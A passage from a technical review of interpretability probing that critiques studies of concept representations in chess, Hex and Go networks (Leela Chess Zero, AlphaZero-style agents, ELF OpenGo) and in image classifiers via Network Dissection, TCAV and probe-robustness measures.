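Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy did not help show which concepts were important to the trained network. The accuracy gained through training may still be a by-product of something else the network learned to compute, as may well be the case for the knight pair. Retraining the network without the concept comes closer to measuring importance. Probe accuracy then dropped noticeably for queen advantage and the bishop pair. It stayed about the same for the less important concepts, much as tense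 could still be decoded from sentence encoders whose task did not require it.

Six concepts are too few to establish much, however. A standard 95% interval for the correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.28 to 0.96, and for 0.92 it runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted each concept's Elo loss from the other five. Predictions based on the linear probe's accuracy were off by 9.6 points on average, barely better than the 10.2 from always guessing the mean of the other five. Predictions based on the neural probe's before-and-after difference were off by only 3.7 points on average.

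But that measure requires a retrained network, and anyone who has one can test importance directly by having it play the games. Researchers usually don't have a retrained version of a large language model, which leaves them only the two measures that predicted importance poorly.

### A falling score without lost information

Pálsson and Björnsson also built a case where they could be sure the information was present. They trained an autoencoder to compress the 768 numbers describing a chessboard into 32 and then reconstruct the original 768 from them. It reproduced the board almost perfectly. Because layers cannot add information, those 32 numbers must contain anything a probe can decode from the reconstruction.

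During training, they probed both the reconstruction and the 32 numbers for whether White has a queen and whether White's queen is on its starting square. Accuracy on the reconstruction kept rising or stayed at 100%. On the 32 numbers, the linear probe's accuracy levelled off and then fell, while the neural probe tracked the information more faithfully. So a linear probe's accuracy can fall when a network still encodes a concept but in a form that is harder for the probe to read. The autoencoder is an artificial example, but the same problem could affect any comparison of linear probes across training or layers.

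### Probing a transformer on shuffled starting positions

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison across layers in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, and also tested their probes under a distribution shift, using Chess960. In this variant, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings are of little use, but most rules and strategic ideas stay the same. The network has 270 million parameters and is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its developers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). It reads the position as a string of characters and plays without search.

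For standard chess, Lomasov and colleagues used a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by strategic theme. For Chess960, they had strong players label 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. They fitted logistic probes, a small neural network, and concept vectors using a method adapted from Schut and colleagues. The logistic probes and concept vectors use the activations of a single token, while the neural network uses those of all 79. Each cell below gives the accuracy of probes trained on standard positions, first when tested on other standard positions and then on Chess960 positions.

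| Concept | Concept vector | Logistic | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of a/b/c pawns | 83.3 → 76.5 | 77.0 → 72.5 | 63.4 → 56.2 |
| Advance of f/g/h pawns | 84.6 → 75.8 | 77.2 → 70.4 | 65.3 → 59.2 |
| Centre control | 77.2 → 72.9 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 57.2 → 51.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 → 72.4 | 79.6 → 67.9 | 62.3 → 53.1 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 → 71.3 | 72.9 → 63.3 | 59.8 → 53.4 |
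| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 → 74.6 | 81.8 → 72.6 | 66.8 → 56.7 |

Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, by 7.6 points on average. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%, but only four of the 18 drops exceed 10 points. The concept vectors may outperform the logistic probes partly because of how they were scored. Their formula has no threshold for a yes/no answer, so their reported accuracy is probably an AUROC, which tends to be higher than accuracy. If the scores for positions with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a direction that classifies 77% of positions correctly will have an AUROC of about 0.85.

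Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. But the drop could also come from the probes, which were fitted to standard positions and may rely on confounders that are common there and rare in Chess960, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both. Fitting new probes on Chess960 should help separate these explanations, but 240 positions are very few for this. Compared with the probes carried over from standard chess, the new logistic probes did worse on all six concepts, the new neural probes did better on all six, and the new concept vectors did better on three and worse on three.

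Evidence from the games themselves is mixed too. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports ratings of 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960, but for a 9-million-parameter version that Lomasov and colleagues did not probe. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own 270-million-parameter network on similar data. In Chess960, 99.36% of its moves were legal, and its rating on the website Lichess was 1571, against 1550 in standard chess. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it fell from third of six in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish's search works as well as before. Their network had clearly learned more than fixed patterns, but its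 strategy adapted less well to Chess960 than its grasp of the rules did.

### Do deeper layers drift from human concepts?

Lomasov and colleagues compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. The logistic probes scored 70–85% in the two early layers and 50–65% by layer 15. One concept vector, for pawn play in the centre, scored 75% at layer 2 but below 50% at layer 15 when tested on Chess960. They interpret the results to mean that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper layers play better but use increasingly "alien" representations.

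The set-up allows a simpler explanation. The network's input includes a candidate move, and Lomasov and colleagues recorded the activations for the move it preferred. Some of their labels describe moves. If the preferred move takes a pawn from a2 to a4, the input nearly determines the label "advance of a/b/c pawns". A probe could detect this label in an early layer but not in later ones, as the network turns the move into a score. Training a probe directly on the position and chosen move would test this, but Lomasov and colleagues report neither that control nor one with an untrained network.

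The autoencoder result is another reason to be cautious about the linear probes. The neural probe's accuracy also fell with depth, but that probe was poorly fitted. It scored lower than the logistic probe on every concept, even though it could have reproduced the logistic probe exactly by ignoring every token but one.

Such a decline is also not a general rule. In AlphaZero, probes could still read many concepts in the later blocks, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites the bishop pair as one that AlphaZero represents most clearly in its middle to late layers. The drift in the 270-million-parameter network is a real pattern in the probe scores, but it is weak evidence that the network's concepts became less human.

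### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

A concept can also be about a future position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They used only the network that proposes moves, without search. This network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so they could guess that information about a move might be stored at the square where the piece will land. A language model that writes from left to right has no corresponding token to examine for a word it has not yet written.

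They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not, and where the opponent's reply is fairly predictable. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The probe has to predict the landing square of the third move, here h4, from the activations before any of these moves. It scores each square y by comparing its activations h_y with those of the first move's landing square, h_1:

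score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

The matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. The probe is simple but not linear, and it has the same form as a transformer's calculation of the attention score between two tokens. It found the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on an untrained copy of Leela.

Jenner and colleagues then intervened on Leela's activations. They altered each position slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that Leela's best move changed while the small network's output barely did. They then copied the altered position's activations for a single square into Leela's run on the original. Doing this at layer 10 for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle,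 the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They also traced how this information travels. Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's square back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections between squares. In more than 10% of the puzzles, cutting only the connection between those two squares lowered the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

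These interventions provide much better evidence that the network uses what the probe decodes than there was for any human-labelled concept in AlphaZero, but they cover a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles, where cutting the single connection even had less effect than cutting all the others. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they draw no immediate conclusions about language models.

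### Longer lines and the opponent's replies

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on an untrained network. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of how far ahead Leela represents moves.

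Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela had two leading candidates for the first move. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it represents both lines at once.

Probes could decode the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those replies had little effect. Leela may encode the replies without using them, or the experiment may have measured the wrong effect. If patching removes Leela's information about the opponent's best defence, Leela should rate its own first move no lower, and perhaps higher. Jenner and colleagues had raised this possibility for the second move. Cruz adds that the experiments cannot show whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

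### Solved inside, wrong at the output

A concept that influences the output may still not decide it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations of each layer of the same Leela network straight to the part that chooses moves, to see which move Leela would play if its computation stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer produced the right solution but the final output was wrong.

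They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The probe still decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. Some of that gap comes from the puzzles, because probes on an untrained network also did worse on them. The interventions also had broadly similar effects, so Leela apparently looked ahead and then chose a different move.

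To find out what overrode the solution, Sandmann and colleagues measured which concepts each layer's preferred moves would promote:

Δc_l = Σ_m π_l(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here π_l(m) is the probability that layer l gives to move m, s is the current position, s_m is the position after the move, and c is one of Stockfish's hand-written terms. Late layers gave increasing probability to moves that made Leela's own king safer and reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers shifted a late layer's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random directions produced.

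With the same push, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The push may therefore have made its play bolder in general, which helps with puzzles because so many of them depend on a sacrifice. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep layers move away from human concepts. Leela's play improved sharply over the last few layers while its preferred moves shifted towards king safety, a familiar human concept.

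Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar conflict in a newer Leela network, using sparse features instead of probes. In one position, the network gave only 28.8% to a queen move that gives immediate checkmate. Switching off a single feature, which marks White's pawn on g2, raised this to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low figure to the network overvaluing defence. They also found that in deeper layers the information relevant to a move becomes concentrated on its start and end squares. A probe that always reads the same token could therefore stop detecting a concept only because the network has moved it to another token.

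The forgotten puzzles suggest that an answer decoded from a language model may not predict its output. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's middle layers contained the correct answer, but its late layers replaced that answer when the prompt included false examples.

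## Concepts in networks that play Hex and Go

Like the Stockfish retraining experiment, two studies from 2022 adapted methods from language research to games. Lovering and colleagues probed an agent that plays Hex, and *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) probed two networks that play Go. Both groups fitted a linear probe at every layer, as language researchers had done with BERT. The Hex study also borrowed selectivity and the behavioural test, a set of inputs that a model should get right only if it can use a particular concept, such as negation. The Go study took its labels from the words in players' comments.

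### Hex boards with and without a bridge

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and no game ends in a draw. The simplest useful pattern is the bridge, which consists of two pieces of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

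Lovering and colleagues took nine patterns from strategy guides. Seven concern making or blocking connections. The other two mark cells neither player should bother to fill, such as dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who takes them. The agent was a small version of AlphaZero for a 9 × 9 board, with eight layers of 512 neurons and a search limited to 64 nodes per move.

The researchers generated Hex boards with a program rather than searching real games for examples. They made 2,500 boards per concept, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. For each positive example, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For each negative example, they kept the same mix of pieces but scattered the ones that had formed the pattern, so a probe can't succeed by counting pieces. But scattering can recreate the pattern by accident. On a 9 × 9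 board, 176 of the 3,240 possible pairs of cells are a bridge apart, so about 5% of the negatives for the bridge could be mislabelled unless the program rejects them.

The selectivity control needed a bigger change because the original assigns random labels to words, and a Hex board has no words. Lovering and colleagues instead kept the true labels and scrambled the boards, moving the contents of each cell to another cell in a consistent way. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but pieces that were next to each other no longer are. They fed these boards to the agent and trained new probes on the resulting activations as the control.

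This control measures something different from the original one. Scrambling makes no difference to a linear probe on the raw board, because the probe can attach the same weights to the cells' new positions, so selectivity at the input should be about zero. In later layers, selectivity measures how much more the network's processing helps the probe when the pieces are arranged as in Hex than when they are scrambled. It also subtracts anything a probe can learn from which cells tend to be occupied. This may explain the low selectivity of the ladder patterns, which run along the edge of the board. Lovering and colleagues suggest that probes found these patterns easily because they have fewer possible positions.

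### Where the agent encodes the patterns

Each pattern came in two versions. In the short-term version, the researchers connected the pattern to the edges of the board, so that using it was enough to win. In the long-term version, the pattern was isolated and could help only later in the game. Probes decoded both versions, with slightly higher selectivity for the short-term one. They decoded long-term patterns best in the middle layers and short-term patterns best in the final layers. Agents with two and four layers showed the same tendency.

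Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term patterns may be represented in later layers because recognising them depends on the whole board and so takes more layers, or because they directly determine the next move and so are encoded near the output. Both explanations could be true. They see a similar arrangement in AlphaZero's chess network, where probes detect "in check" best in later layers and material imbalance best in earlier ones.

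How the boards were built suggests a third explanation. A bridge connected to both edges almost guarantees a win. If scattering the bridge's pieces breaks that connection, the label "bridge" means nearly the same thing as "this player is winning" on these boards, and the last layers have to compute who is winning anyway. Boards where the player is winning without a bridge would help separate the two concepts.

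### Tests that the agent must pass to win

Lovering and colleagues built another 100 boards for each concept to test whether the agent acts on it. For the bridge, they connected Black's two pieces to Black's edges and gave White a chain that reached the bridge from both sides. White then plays into one of the two shared cells. Black wins by taking the other shared cell and loses with any other move.

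Such tests are easy to build in Hex because a program can generate the position, the rules leave one correct reply, and the result of the game shows whether the agent found it. A sentence usually has several acceptable continuations, so researchers testing language models usually have to decide what counts as a pass.

Even in Hex, a behavioural test has to use positions where the agent needs the concept to win. The agent's reward depends only on winning, so it has no reason to win quickly. In one position where it already had a guaranteed win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A test that counted every detour as a failure would have underestimated the agent's ability. The same problem affects the results for dead and captured cells. At the end of training, the agent still filled useless cells in about a quarter of the tests. It may not recognise them, or it may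 recognise them and lose nothing by playing there. Probes decoded these two concepts less well than most of the others, which is some evidence that the agent doesn't recognise them.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the positive concepts to win. But every forced position requires it to stop a chain that is about to win, so it might pass the test without distinguishing a bridge from the other patterns. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, though they note that scores differed somewhat between concepts. They also did not check whether the agent failed on the same boards where the probe failed. The two kinds of test have therefore been shown to agree only for whole concepts, which is weaker evidence that the network uses a concept than editing activations gave for Leela Chess Zero.

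### Search finds the move first

Lovering and colleagues ran both kinds of test on copies of the agent from throughout training. The agent began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through, and the search began choosing the right moves before the network began predicting them. Probe accuracy started to rise only after behaviour had improved, although both levelled off near the end of training. The researchers conclude that the search discovers the concepts first and the network learns them as it learns to predict the search's choices.

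The order fits the way AlphaZero trains, but search may work without the concept. It can identify the winning reply to an attack on a bridge by looking two moves ahead and finding that the alternatives lose. The first sign of a bridge concept anywhere in the agent could then be what the network later learns from search. The comparison also depends on the threshold. The researchers dated each "first improvement" to a 5% rise over the starting value, but behavioural and probe scores may rise at different rates.

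They also tested whether the agent first had to learn the layout of the board. Its network receives the board as a plain list of cells, with nothing to indicate which ones touch. They compared the first-layer weights for each pair of cells and found that the weights of neighbouring cells gradually became more similar, until they almost reproduced the real layout about three-quarters of the way through training. This began at about the same time as the probes started to improve, so the agent seems to have learned the layout and the patterns together.

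### Go concepts from players' comments

Go players place stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Much of the game's vocabulary, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative), is hard to turn into code. Tomlin and colleagues therefore used games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers had reviewed the games of weaker players move by move. They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments, whose median length was 14 words.

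The researchers labelled each position by whether its comment contained each of 30 Go terms. Sixty ordinary words served as controls, half of them chosen to match the frequencies of the Go terms. They also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board: walls, cuts, eyes (empty areas surrounded by one colour) and ladders. They defined a wall, for instance, as a row of at least four adjacent stones of one colour.

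The study probed two Go networks. One was trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games. The other, ELF OpenGo, is a much stronger open-source program trained in the style of AlphaZero. Probes for board patterns had an average AUROC of 0.96 in the first network and 0.98 in the second. Probes for Go terms averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, but their scores varied widely from term to term.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo | Rough meaning |
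|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 | Attack on a stone approaching a corner |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 | Standard local sequence |
| Fuseki | 0.85 | 0.84 | Opening |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 | Repeating capture |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 | Stones in a row |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 | Surrounded empty space |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 | Move that separates two groups |
| Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 | Initiative |
| Up | 0.56 | 0.58 | Towards the centre |

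Probes detected the board patterns best in early layers and the Go terms best in middle to late ones. Tomlin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the later layers encode high-level abstractions like those in the comments. The scores for the two networks were also correlated across words (0.97), although the networks had different designs, inputs and training. The finding therefore transferred, but only between two networks that play the same game.

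The highest scores are weak evidence for abstraction. *Fuseki* means the opening, and pincers and joseki would also come up mostly in reviewers' comments on the opening, so a probe could do well on all three words just by detecting that the board is nearly empty. The control word "opponents" also reached 0.85 and 0.89, and in ELF OpenGo only "pincer" scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the word and certain Go concepts. If so, a probe can predict a word very well because of something other than its meaning.

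The Go terms were significantly easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy, so what the network learned in training did contribute to the result. But the games had about 48 comments each, and Tomlin and colleagues do not report keeping each game's comments together when they split the data for cross-validation. Similar positions with comments by the same reviewer may therefore have appeared in both the training and test sets.

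### How noisy labels limit a probe's score

Reviewers often leave out what both players can see, such as an obvious eye, and sometimes mention things that never happened on the board. Even a perfect eye detector would therefore score poorly at predicting the word "eye". Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a formula for the effect:

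measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β) / 2

Here α is the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative, and β is the share labelled negative that are really positive. A perfect detector would therefore score 1 − (α + β)/2 on these labels.

Suppose that 10% of the comments containing the word "eye" refer to boards without eyes, and 50% of the comments without the word refer to boards that have them. The ceiling on a probe's score is then 0.70, close to the actual scores for "eye". The same noise would shrink a true difference of 0.05 between two networks to 0.02. Probe scores for language models have a similar limit when people or other models supply the labels. If one label in ten is wrong in each class, the ceiling is 0.90.

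The formula does not explain why the Go terms peak in later layers. As long as α + β is below 1, a higher true AUROC always gives a higher measured one, so this kind of noise does not change which layer scores highest, apart from chance variation.

But the formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the position once the true label is known, and reviewers' omissions are not random. They probably mention an eye when it matters for the next move. The probe may then learn to predict when eyes are worth mentioning. This would also favour later layers, where the network is choosing a move. The probe's score could then exceed the ceiling even if it were no better at detecting eyes.

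For some concepts, a program can supply exact labels instead. The word "alive" scored only 0.63 and 0.67 in comments, but a solver can prove whether a group of stones can avoid capture. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 such problems solved on full-size boards. These are too few to train a probe but could help test one.

A concept defined by exact rules can still differ from the one a network uses. An expert player who commented on a later study of Go argued that strong networks probably track how many moves a capture would realistically take, rather than the literal number of liberties. Capturing a group with only two liberties can take three moves. A probe for the literal count could then do badly because the network has learned something more useful, as Stockfish's network apparently did with king safety.

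### Reading ladders

Ladders were by far the hardest of the four board patterns to decode. In a ladder, one player threatens capture with every move, and the other keeps escaping by a single step, so the stones zigzag across the board. The attacker usually wins when the ladder reaches the edge, but a defending stone in its path, called a ladder breaker, can save the group. Beginners learn this early, but when *ELF OpenGo* (2019) tested its program on 100 ladder positions during training, the program still made mistakes late on, even with four times as much search. The paper suggests that convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, may memorise particular ladders.

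Tomlin and colleagues link their low probe score to this known weakness. But their label marks any move that starts or continues a ladder, whether or not the ladder works. The labeling rule depends on counting one group's liberties, so a low score doesn't show that the network fails to read ahead to the far side of the board.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, probed for the outcome of ladders. They trained two ten-block networks on human games, one purely convolutional and one with some transformer blocks, which can connect distant points directly. They then froze both networks and trained an added output to predict whether the defender would escape. On 166,500 test ladders, accuracy was 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one. Half the ladders in the data were escapes, but the 59% can't be compared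 directly with the 50% expected from guessing, because Ju and colleagues counted uncertain answers as wrong. A network that was uncertain about 30% of the ladders and right about 85% of the rest would score about 60%. They also report no results for untrained networks, so some of the gap could come from the transformer blocks' ability to carry information across the board, even without training.

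The two networks differed similarly in play. An earlier team had built a program that beats strong Go engines by leading them to form large circular groups, whose safety they misjudge. It succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and against the mixed network in 23.91%. The mixed network also predicted the final ownership of points more accurately on boards with these groups. As in the Hex study, the internal and behavioural measures improved together, but a comparison of only two networks cannot show that one caused the other.

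KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go engines, would be a poor subject for a ladder probe because the probe could read part of the answer from the network's input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) lists among the network's inputs which stones a ladder can capture and which moves would catch the opponent in a ladder.

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) studied Leela Zero, a convolutional network with 40 blocks and no ladder inputs. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether the ladder had a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied activations from the board with the breaker into the network's run on the board without it. Copying a single channel (number 118 of 256) in the first five blocks, a total of 1,805 numbers, produced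 79.9% of the full change in log probability, enough to lower the 39.7% to about 5.6%. The signal appeared about as early as it could, since information moves at most two points per block in each direction.

Channel 118 affects how Leela Zero evaluates these ladders, but it does not detect whether a ladder is present. When Du moved one stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the preferred moves changed completely while the channel stayed almost the same. A probe trained only on Du's pairs could therefore reach high accuracy using this channel, and a researcher might label it "the ladder fails", but the probe would give the same output on boards with no ladder. The channel is also specific to ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. The other three directions seem to have similar channels of their own, so a frozen probe fitted to one direction could fail on the others, even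 though a player would call them all ladders.

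## Concept vectors in image classifiers

Few visual concepts have an exact rule like the one for a bridge in Hex, so researchers who probe image classifiers usually define a concept by collecting pictures of it. They must then check whether the direction they find represents the concept or something else the pictures share.

### Single units

An older approach looks for concepts in one unit at a time. A unit in a convolutional network applies the same filter all over the image and produces a map of where it responds. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with labelled areas for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They kept the strongest 0.5% of each unit's responses and measured the overlap with each concept:

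IoU = (area where the unit responds and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

If the IoU exceeded 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for the concept it matched best.

They also replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random mixtures of all 256, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that single units detected fell by 80%. Concepts therefore align with single units much more often than with arbitrary directions. But an ordinary linear probe would score the same before and after the rotation, because rotating its weights the same way gives the same predictions. The sparse probes used on AlphaZero are an exception, since their penalty favours concepts represented by few activations.

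### From stripes to zebras

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) to represent concepts that may be spread over many units. To build one for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then fits a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets at some layer. The CAV, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length 1. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of their experiments. Some later methods represent a concept as a region of activation space instead of a direction.

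The classifier's accuracy shows whether stripes can be decoded. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, measures whether moving along the vector affects a prediction. For a zebra image x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f_l(x)) · v

Here h is the part of the network that turns the activations at layer l into the score for "zebra", and ∇h is its gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this number is positive:

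TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

Suppose a layer has two activations and we have four zebra images. The last column repeats the calculation with a slightly different CAV, like one a researcher might get from a different batch of random pictures.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | S with v = (0.8, 0.6) | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
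| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the first vector, stripes seem to push the classifier towards "zebra". With the second, the score is 0.5, which means stripes have no consistent influence. To guard against such chance results, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with new random pictures and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, one layer where "dotted" had scored high for zebras failed this test. In the layers that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept.

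The TCAV paper also tested the method against a known answer. The researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written across the bottom, and varied how often the word matched the picture. Each network's accuracy on photographs without words showed how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this accuracy.

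TCAV provides better evidence than probe accuracy that a network uses a concept, because it measures how a change in the activations would affect the output. But it tests the effect of a direction, so a mistake about what that direction represents carries over to the interpretation of the score. Retraining the concept vector with new random pictures won't reveal a confounder shared by all the striped pictures, because the confounder will give stable scores too. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, add that a researcher's list may include several concepts mildly related to a prediction but omit the main one. They describe a check that measures how much of the network's accuracy a model can recover from the concept scores alone.

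Concept vectors can do well on such a check even if they don't match their labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies classifiers that predict an image's class from its scores on a set of concept vectors. A similar number of random directions worked about as well as the trained concept vectors, because enough random directions together preserve most of the information in the activations.

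### Probes trained without the object

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe can be without any examples of its concept. They probed a late layer of ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object in Broden, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For horses, the procedure works like this:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
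3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, 100 with horses and 100 without.

The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy across the 148 objects, and the false-positive probes averaged 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two directions for each object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

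Synthetic images that strongly activated the standard "car" direction contained vegetation and stretches of road. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part this direction shared with the false-positive probe, the vegetation and road became much less prominent.

The 74% is good evidence that high accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects its object. But it doesn't mean that scenery alone gives 74%. The false positives for "horse" might include cows, which resemble horses in more than their surroundings. Broden also merges collections that labelled different things, so a few images without a "horse" label may contain a horse.

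The similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret because the procedure raises it. The false positives already lie far along the first probe's direction, and both probes use the same 50 negative images. Suppose each direction were the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives, and random variation between images outweighed any real difference. Two unrelated sets of positives would then give directions with a similarity of about 0.5, because both subtract the same negative average. A better baseline would be a third probe that separates 50 randomly chosen images without horses from the same 50 negatives.

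### Why a hundred images can always be separated

For images of the usual size, the layer that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 100,352 activations. All 148 standard probes classified their 100 training images perfectly. They could hardly have failed, because a linear probe can fit the labels exactly if it can solve

w · z_i + b = y_i for every image i

where z_i are the image's activations and y_i is its label. With n images and d activations, this is n equations in d + 1 unknowns. Unless the activations of some images happen to line up in a special way, there is a solution for any labels whenever n is at most d + 1. On a flat sheet, where d = 2, a straight line can divide three points however they are labelled, as long as they are not in a row. With four points it can fail, as it did for the four positions with queens in the toy network.

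If the labels are random, the chance that a linear probe can separate them is

2^(1−n) × Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The chance is 1 up to n = d + 1, exactly one half at n = 2(d + 1), and close to 0 soon after that when d is large. For ResNet50, the halfway point is about 200,000 images. For AlphaZero, with 16,384 activations, it is 32,770 positions. McGrath and colleagues trained on 100,000 positions, or at least half that for yes/no concepts, so their probes had no realistic chance of fitting random labels perfectly.

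Accuracy on new images is still a fair test of whether a probe can predict the concept. But with so few training images, infinitely many directions separate them perfectly, and the fitting procedure determines which one the probe uses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that two common optimisation methods produce significantly different vectors. The same arithmetic applies to language models. A linear probe on the 4,096 activations of one token in Llama-3-8B can fit any labels on up to 4,097 texts, though more data narrows the choice of directions.

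### Measuring what a probe responds to

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to use alongside accuracy. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random pictures that do not contain the object. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from the area the object occupies. Robustness measures how little the probe's output changes under alterations that should not matter, such as mirroring the image or removing its colour.

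They also tried other ways to fit the direction. A segmentation probe learns from the object's labelled outline to predict where it is in the image. A mixed probe averages the directions of the standard and segmentation probes. They also made a translation-invariant version of each, which sums each channel over the 49 positions and so has 2,048 weights instead of 100,352. Each cell below gives the ordinary version first and the translation-invariant one second. These results come from separate runs, so the standard probe's accuracy differs slightly from 81%.

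| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 82.9% → 84.8% | 55.1% → 57.1% | 0.161 → 0.186 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% → 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.9% | 0.143 → 0.155 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% → 72.8% | 59.0% → 60.7% | 0.231 → 0.225 |
| Mixed | 83.1% → 84.8% | 57.1% → 58.6% | 0.193 → 0.205 |

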